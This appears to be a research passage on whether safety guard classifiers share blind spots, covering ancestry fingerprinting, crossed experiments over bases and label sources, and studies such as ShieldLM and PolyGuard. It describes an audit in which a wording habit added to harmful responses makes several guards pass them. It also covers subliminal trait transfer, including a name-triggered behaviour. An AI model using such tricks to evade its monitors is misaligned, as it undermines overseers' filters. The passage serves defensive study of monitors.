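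A sounder approach is to infer ancestry from material unrelated to safety. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 chat models for one-word answers in four languages, such as a random number, a favourite colour or the name of a city. The distribution of answers differs between models, so it works as a fingerprint. Assigning each model to the family of its nearest neighbour was right 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance, and collecting the answers cost about $34. One endpoint that a company sold as its own flagship model was indistinguishable from an open Qwen model.

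Fingerprints from next words can be more specific. Wu and colleagues tested five models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned from published bases. The true base was among the two closest candidates for all five but the closest for only one. In that case, the fingerprint matched the model to a math-specialized version of Qwen, while a guess based on size and tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) gave the general version. When they removed the true base from the candidates, the closest match was still a model from the same developer, so a close match does not prove direct descent.

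No published study tests either method on guards. Bruckner excluded guard and moderation models, and a guard that can only answer "safe" or "unsafe" cannot name a favourite colour. Next-word fingerprints are more promising for open guards because researchers can read the model's internal predictions even when it outputs only a verdict. In the *TokenPrint* data, a base model and its instruction-tuned version were still very similar (0.81), but fine-tuning a model to produce only verdicts may change it more.

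Mistakes in inferred ancestry weaken the estimated effect. If siblings have an average φ of 0.50 and unrelated pairs 0.30, and 4 in 10 of the pairs coded as siblings are actually unrelated, the measured gap is 0.12 instead of 0.20. The researcher should therefore finalize the inferred families before running the guards on any safety items, and report results for documented and inferred ancestry separately.

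### Whether ancestry improves predictions

To show that ancestry helps predict how a new model will behave, the researcher has to make predictions for models left out of the fitting, because a significant coefficient is not enough. Tamura and colleagues did this for accuracy on six benchmarks. Their method gives each model and each question a list of numbers that together predict whether the model answers correctly, with a penalty when a parent and its child get very different lists. A baseline method used each model's architecture, size and type (fine-tuned, merged or other), but not its parents. A third method averaged the results of a model's relatives on each question.

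| Correlation between predicted and actual accuracy | Family links plus question results | Average of relatives | Baseline without parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models derived from Qwen 2.5-7B (18 test models) | 0.719 | 0.367 | 0.460 |
| Mixed models (200 test models) | 0.579 | 0.523 | 0.256 |

For the mixed models, the gap between the best method and the baseline is large and unlikely to be chance. The advantage is uncertain for the Qwen family, which had only 18 test models. The 95% interval runs from about 0.38 to 0.89 for the correlation of 0.719, and from about 0 to 0.76 for the correlation of 0.460. The abstract puts the gain at 7 to 10 percentage points, much less than the gaps in the table, but does not identify the comparison.

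Ancestry may not account for the whole gain. The best method also used the similarity between questions, which the baseline lacked, and its mathematical structure differs from the baseline's. The plain average of relatives is a cleaner test because it uses only ancestry and past results. It clearly beat the baseline on the mixed models but did worse within the Qwen family, where all the models have nearly the same ancestors, so knowing them adds little.

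How well ancestry worked as a predictor also varied by skill. Within the Qwen family, the average of a model's relatives predicted its multi-step reasoning fairly well (0.612) but its instruction-following poorly (0.175). Tamura and colleagues infer that fine-tuning changes instruction-following a great deal and leaves other abilities closer to those of the parent. Recognizing harmful text could resemble either kind of skill. A guard model's knowledge of slang or chemistry may come from its base model, while its standard for what counts as harmful comes mainly from fine-tuning.

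These results concern accuracy, and two guards can be equally accurate without missing the same items. The averaging method would suit safety classifiers better if it predicted individual misses. To test this, a researcher could hold out one guard and use its relatives' results to predict which harmful items it misses, then do the same with equally accurate guards from other families. If the relatives consistently give better predictions across many held-out guards, an operator choosing a second filter has a reason to check its ancestry.

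## Controlled comparisons that change only the base model or the label source

A vendor's base model, annotators and policy usually occur together, so a regression over released models usually can't separate their effects. A researcher who trains the classifiers can change one of these at a time. No study appears to have done this in full for safety classifiers, but several have done part of it.

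### Three bases, three label sources and three seeds

All the classifiers learn from the same prompts under the same written policy, with the same training recipe. Three things vary:

- Base model: for example, three pretrained models of similar size from different developers.
- Label source: for example, a team of human annotators and two unrelated teacher models, each of which labels every training prompt.
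- Seed: this sets the order of the training examples and the starting values of any newly added weights. The pretrained weights stay the same.

Three of each gives 27 classifiers, which form 27 × 26 / 2 = 351 pairs:

| The pair shares | Pairs | How they arise |
|---|---|---|
| Base and labels (only the seed differs) | 27 | 9 combinations of base and labels × 3 pairs of seeds |
| Base only | 81 | 3 bases × 3 pairs of label sources × 9 pairings of seeds |
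| Labels only | 81 | 3 label sources × 3 pairs of bases × 9 pairings of seeds |
| Neither | 162 | 18 pairs of combinations × 9 pairings of seeds |

The researcher averages φ (or another measure of association) within each group. The base effect is the average for pairs that share only the base model minus the average for pairs that share neither the base model nor the label source. The label effect is the average for pairs that share only the label source minus the average for pairs that share neither.

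Suppose each classifier again misses 82% of its 100 hard items and 2% of the other 900. Of a classifier's 100 hard items, 40 are hard for every classifier, 15 are hard because of its base, 30 are hard because of its labels, and 15 are hard only for its combination of base and labels. For example, a base may handle a dialect poorly, and one label source may rarely mark harm in that dialect. Either a better base or better labels would have been enough to catch those items.

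| The pair shares | Hard items in common | φ | Of 100 misses by one, the other catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base and labels | 100 | 0.64 | 32 |
| Labels only | 70 | 0.43 | 52 |
| Base only | 55 | 0.32 | 61 |
| Neither | 40 | 0.21 | 71 |

The base effect is 0.32 − 0.21 = 0.11, and the label effect is 0.43 − 0.21 = 0.21 (all differences use unrounded values). Sharing a base has a larger effect when the pair also shares labels, raising φ from 0.43 to 0.64, an increase of 0.21 instead of 0.11. The difference of 0.11 between these two increases is the interaction, and it comes entirely from the 15 items that are hard only for one combination of base model and label source.

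A developer planning a second guard usually starts from an existing base and an existing set of labels. In the example, retraining with a new seed catches 32 of the first guard's 100 misses. A new base raises that to 52, new labels to 61, and both to 71, so new labels are the better choice if the two cost the same. Changing both gains 39 items, fewer than the 49 from adding the separate gains, because either change alone already removes the 15 combination-specific items.

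Pairs that share neither base model nor label source still share the prompts, the policy and the training recipe, so their φ of 0.21 is probably higher than it would be for two guards from unconnected developers. To measure the effect of shared prompts, the researcher can train every combination on two separate samples of prompts, as Bommasani and colleagues did with census data, which doubles the number of classifiers to 54.

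The training method should also stay the same, but the choice of method may affect the result. Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the base model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged, so guards trained that way may keep more of the base's blind spots. Repeating a few combinations of base model and label source with the other method would show whether the choice matters.

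### Seed-only pairs as a ceiling

Two classifiers that differ only in seed won't make identical errors, and their φ shows how much overlap is possible in practice. In Littlewood and Miller's model, each combination of base model and label source has its own difficulty for every item, which here is the share of seeds whose classifier gets the item wrong. The covariance of two combinations' difficulties across items can't exceed the product of their standard deviations. So, apart from chance variation, φ between classifiers from two different combinations can't exceed the geometric mean of their seed-only φ values.

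Pairs that differ only in seed give the other numbers a scale. In the example, φ is 0.21 for pairs that share neither the base model nor the label source and 0.64 for pairs that share both. Sharing only the base model raises φ by a quarter of that difference, and sharing only the label source raises it by half. If seed-only pairs had a φ of 0.35 instead, a same-base φ of 0.32 would mean that new labels reduce error correlation little more than a new seed does.

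The researcher should check that the seeds really differ. For *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used a public set of small language models, some of which had supposedly started from different random weights. They found that these models had all started from the same weights, and had to train replacements.

The 351 pairs are not independent, because they come from only three bases and three label sources. A permutation test for the base effect can shuffle the base names within each label source, keeping the seeds of each base and label combination together. This gives 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 arrangements, but only 36 are distinct, because renaming the bases the same way in every label source doesn't change which pairs share a base. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/36, or 0.028. With two bases it would be 0.25, and with four it would be 1/576.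 Once there are enough seeds to measure the ceiling, adding a fourth base helps more than adding seeds.

### Matching accuracy

Base models and label sources differ in quality, and a difference in quality can look like a difference in blind spots. Suppose all 27 classifiers rank the harmful items identically, but one label source is too lenient, so the nine classifiers trained on it miss 30% of harmful items while the other 18 miss 10%. Any two classifiers with the same labels then have a φ of 1. Two classifiers with different labels have a φ of 1 if both miss 10%, and 0.51 if one misses 10% and the other 30%. Pairs with different labels therefore average 0.67, and the label effect appears to be 0.33 even though no label source gives its classifiers a distinct blind spot.

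Matching the false alarm rates would remove the whole effect in this example. If some classifiers are better than others, the researcher can add a second analysis that sets each classifier's threshold to give the same miss rate on a separate set of harmful items. Choosing base models of similar size also helps.

The size of the label effect depends on how much the label sources disagree. If two teacher models give 98% of the training prompts the same label, the classifiers trained on their labels will be similar, but this wouldn't show that label sources matter little in general. The study should therefore report how often the sources agree on the training prompts. Agreement can be low even among people. *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) used three annotators to judge whether each of 50 texts per language was harmful. Their average agreement was 0.46 on Krippendorff's α, a chance-corrected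 measure on which 1 is perfect.

The test labels should come from people who labelled none of the training data, so that they favour none of the three label sources.

### Guards trained on the same data over different bases

The nearest published case to a pure change of base is ShieldLM, a guard that explains its verdicts. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *ShieldLM*, collected 13,252 training examples in English and Chinese, each with a person's judgment of whether the response was safe. They then trained six different base models on them:

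| Base model | Accuracy on their own test set | Red Team | Implicit Toxicity | DiaSafety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B | 89.3% | 85.0% | 80.4% | 71.6% |
| Baichuan2-13B | 89.8% | 81.5% | 76.8% | 71.6% |
| Llama3-8B | 89.3% | 81.2% | 79.4% | 69.1% |
| InternLM2-7B | 89.4% | 84.2% | 81.0% | 67.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 88.8% | 79.0% | 75.6% | 72.9% |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 90.0% | 77.5% | 79.3% | 69.7% |
| Highest minus lowest | 1.2 points | 7.5 points | 5.4 points | 5.0 points |

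The choice of base model made almost no difference on text like the training data. Accuracy varied by 1.2 points, which is within sampling error for a test set of 1,135 items, where an accuracy of 89% is uncertain by about 1.8 points either way. The gaps were four to six times as wide on the three outside datasets. Probably the labelled examples determine most verdicts on familiar text, and the guard relies more on what its base model learned in pretraining when the text is unfamiliar.

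A controlled study needs to test the classifiers on text from a source that supplied no training data, and on a category of harm, such as self-harm, that the researcher removed from training. Changing the base model may well have a small effect on error correlation for familiar text and a large effect for the held-out category, while changing the label source may well do the opposite. A single average over all the test items could hide both effects.

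Each of the six versions got about 125 of the 1,135 test items wrong, but the accuracies don't show how many of those errors the versions share.

Kumar and colleagues varied the training data as well as the base model for PolyGuard, a safety classifier covering 17 languages. They trained three base models on each of three datasets: machine translations of an English safety dataset, real conversations between users and chatbots, and both together. The nine resulting classifiers form 36 pairs, of which nine share a base, nine share training data, and 18 share neither.

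| | Translated data | Real conversations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **F1 on PolyGuard's own benchmark** | | | |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.0 | 64.7 | 83.8 |
| Ministral-8B | 84.3 | 63.1 | 83.4 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 82.2 | 59.4 | 80.1 |
| **Average recall on outside toxicity and safety datasets** | | | |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.8% | 82.3% | 81.3% |
| Ministral-8B | 77.1% | 85.8% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74.8% | 72.2% | 78.8% |

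On PolyGuard's own benchmark, which consists of translated text, changing the training data shifted F1 by around 20 points, while changing the base model shifted it by at most 5. On the outside datasets, the effect of the training data depended on the base model. Replacing translated data with real conversations raised the Ministral guard's recall by almost 9 points but lowered the small Qwen guard's by almost 3. Kumar and colleagues ran each evaluation only once because of limited computing power, so there are no pairs that differ only in seed, and it is hard to tell how much of this is chance.

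The datasets also differ in their label sources. For the translated data, Kumar and colleagues combined the original dataset's labels with those of Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o, and used a large Llama model to settle conflicts. For the real conversations, they used GPT-4o alone. The differences between columns therefore mix the effects of the prompts and the label source. Relabelling the translated data with GPT-4o alone and training a second set of guards on those labels would separate the two effects.

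The papers by Zhang and colleagues and by Kumar and colleagues report averages over whole test sets for these variants, not verdicts on individual items. But where the trained variants are available, anyone could run them on one shared test set and count their joint misses without any new training. Zhang and colleagues have released ShieldLM, and Kumar and colleagues promised to publish their models, code and data. GuardReasoner, a guard that writes out its reasoning, also comes in several sizes trained on one dataset, so its versions share labels but differ in capacity. Hu's public verdicts cover four guards that differ in developer, labels and policy all at once, so they can't substitute for these comparisons.

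### Eight language models fine-tuned on one dataset

In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), three researchers at the insurer Munich RE, tried to measure whether models fail together when they share training data, input features or a pretrained foundation model. None of their tasks concerns safety, but their text experiment resembles the training of guard models.

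Li and colleagues fine-tuned eight language models with LoRA on 900 short pieces of financial news, labelled positive, negative or neutral, and tested them on 900 more. The base models included Mistral, Qwen2, Falcon, BLOOM and two generations of Llama. Errors on the same items were correlated for most pairs of models, more widely than in a similar experiment with image classifiers. The researchers attribute this to the transformer architecture that all eight models share.

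The experiment can't support that explanation, because every pair also shares the 900 examples and their labels. In the crossed design, all 28 pairs would fall into the group that shares only the labels. Without pairs that share neither, we can't tell how much of the correlation comes from shared labels and how much from news items that any model would find ambiguous. The image classifiers aren't a suitable baseline either, because they classified different items and most were not pretrained.

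Li and colleagues' statistic also makes comparison harder. They used φ_K, a coefficient for categorical data that runs from 0 to 1. Because it has no sign, two classifiers whose errors coincide less often than chance would also appear correlated.

Their other two experiments are less relevant to guards. On house prices, eight models that each lacked a different input feature made moderately to strongly correlated errors, and the correlation was strongest when the missing features were unimportant. Guards all read the whole text, so none of them lacks an input feature in this way.

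Li and colleagues' experiment on shared foundation models measures whether a base that does well on one dataset tends to do well on another. They fine-tuned each foundation model on several datasets and correlated the average error rates between datasets. Error rates on three text datasets about sentiment and emotion were highly correlated, while those on a fourth, about news topics, were less so. A guard's developer might use this to choose a base, but the datasets contain different items, so the result cannot show whether two classifiers with the same base fail on the same ones. The correlations are also uncertain because there were only eight text bases. A correlation of 0.7 from eight points has a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.94.

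### Changing what the teacher supplies

ThinkGuard (Wen et al.) comes close to an experiment on label sources. It compares Llama Guard 3 trained on human labels alone with the same model trained on those labels plus critiques written by two large language models. The critiques raised F1 from 56.0 to 63.5 on a set of real chat conversations and from 73.8 to 78.7 on WildGuardMix, but lowered it slightly on the other two benchmarks. So a teacher's written explanations can change a guard's behaviour even when every label stays the same, but the comparison does not show what would happen if other people had supplied the labels.

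Zhang and colleagues normally had GPT-4 write an explanation for each human label, but in one version they used GPT-3.5 as the teacher instead. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 2.0 points on the four test sets, compared with 3.7 to 5.3 points when they left the explanations out. Neither team reported whether the two versions of its guard missed different items, which an operator who might run both would need to know.

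### An audit of nine guards by training data

An August 2026 audit by Feng and colleagues is the best evidence that labels can give different guards the same weakness. The audit found that responses with one wording habit are almost always labelled harmless in two public training datasets, WildGuardMix and GR-Train. This is true of all 10,651 such responses in WildGuardMix and 19,636 of the 19,750 in GR-Train. A guard could learn to treat the habit as a sign that a response is harmless.

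To test this, they took 282 harmful responses, added the habit in three different wordings, and counted how many responses each guard had caught before but now passed in at least one version. As a control, they added three neutral sentences instead. Five of the nine guards have known training data:

| Guard | Training data | Lost detections with the habit | Lost detections with neutral text |
|---|---|---|---|
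| WildGuard, 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner, 1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner, 8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2, 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning, 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The two guards trained on Aegis2 data lost barely more detections to the habit than to neutral text. Aegis2 contains 5,200 synthetic safe responses that express harmlessness in more varied ways, which may have kept the guards from relying on one habit. A label effect would produce this ordering, and the neutral-text control makes general sensitivity to added text an unlikely explanation.

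However, the guards differ in much more than their data. NVIDIA made both of the Aegis2 guards, so its training methods could explain their low rates. WildGuard has a Mistral base, while the larger NVIDIA guard has a Llama base. Size matters too. In each of the three families with two sizes, the smaller version lost 6 to 7 points more than the larger one, averaged over all of the audit's settings. The 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 lost 18.1%, in the range of the guards trained on the two audited datasets, while the 8-billion-parameter version lost 6.4%. Size cannot explain everything, because GuardReasoner and Nemotron Safety Guard V2 both have 8 billion parameters but differ by 10 points. There are only ten ways to split five guards into groups of three and two, so a permutation test could not give a p-value below 0.10.

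The audit also doesn't measure joint misses. WildGuard lost about 106 of the 282 detections and the small GuardReasoner about 61, and anywhere from none to all of the 61 could be among the 106. Comparing those losses item by item would show whether guards that learned the same habit miss the same responses.

A controlled version would take fairly little compute. The researcher would train one base separately on WildGuardMix as it stands and on a version with added harmful examples that contain the habit, using three seeds for each. If the weakness disappeared only in the second version, the labels would be the cause. Repeating this on two more bases would show whether some bases pick up the habit more readily. Feng and colleagues instead disabled a small share of the internal components in seven trained guards, which reduced the average loss from 16.4% to 3.4% and barely changed F1 on the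 same dataset. The weakness can therefore be removed after training, but the components responsible could have come from the base or from the fine-tuning.

### Traits that pass through generated data

Teacher models may pass on more than their labels show. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a preference, for example for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too, although the data never mentioned them. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the original study, reports that the preference passed between models with the same base but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

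If this also happens with harm labels, guards that share the teacher's base would inherit its blind spots most strongly. Two guards trained on the same labels but built on different bases would then inherit different weaknesses, and the crossed design would show an interaction between base and label source.

Later experiments have complicated the role of the base. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports tests in both directions between an OLMo and a Qwen model, with preferences for cats, dogs and tigers. None passed, and the largest increase over the untrained student was 1.3 points. Tang and colleagues found that a shared base isn't necessary but helps a great deal. They ran thousands of teacher and student pairs of small models and counted how often the student's preference ended up above that of every control student, which would happen by chance in about 6%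 of runs at most:

| Teacher and student | Pythia models | OLMo models |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 86% |
| Same starting weights, different data order (Pythia) or corpus (OLMo) | 47% | 37% |
| Different starting weights, same data order or corpus | 16% | 48% |
| Both different | 19% | 37% |

The share was 18% between Pythia models of different sizes and 14% between Pythia and OLMo. The transferred preferences were also much weaker across models. In the successful Pythia runs, the probability of naming the target animal rose by a median of 35 points for the same model and 0.8 points when both starting weights and data order differed.

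The pattern changed when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word instead of from sampled text. Preferences then passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In 13 of the 30 pairs, that teacher passed on more than a teacher built from the student's own base model.

These results suggest different predictions for different kinds of label:

- Human labels contain no signal from a teacher model, so this mechanism should add nothing to the overlap.
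- Plain verdicts from a teacher model hold at most one bit per item, much less than a sequence of numbers, so any hidden transfer is probably weak. It should be strongest where the guard and the teacher have the same base.
- Written critiques offer more room for transfer. ThinkGuard learned from critiques by GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter Llama-based model, and is itself built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The second teacher is therefore a relative but not the same base, where transfer from sampled text was usually weak.
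- Training on a teacher's probabilities may pass on its blind spots whatever the guard's base. In the crossed design this would appear as a label effect and not as an interaction.

All of these predictions extrapolate from animal preferences to harm judgments. Dubiński and colleagues made that step slightly less speculative by showing that more complex behaviour can pass between models with the same base. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on the teacher's number sequences did the same on 23.5% of such prompts and never with men's names. A guard's blind spot is similarly conditional, since the guard judges most texts correctly and fails on a certain kind. But the French behaviour transferred only partially, and several of their experiments worked better or only worked with the teacher's probabilities.

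The crossed design can test for hidden transfer if each of three teacher models has the same base as one of the three groups of guards. The researcher has to compare four kinds of guard with the teacher, because a guard with the teacher's base would share some of its misses even if it had learned from other labels. Suppose φ between the guards' misses and the teacher's is 0.30 for guards that share neither its base nor its labels, 0.40 for those that share only the base and 0.45 for those that share only the labels. If the two effects add up, guards that share both should have a φ of 0.55. A value clearly above that, on new items and with several seeds, would be evidence that labels pass on more to guards with the teacher's base.
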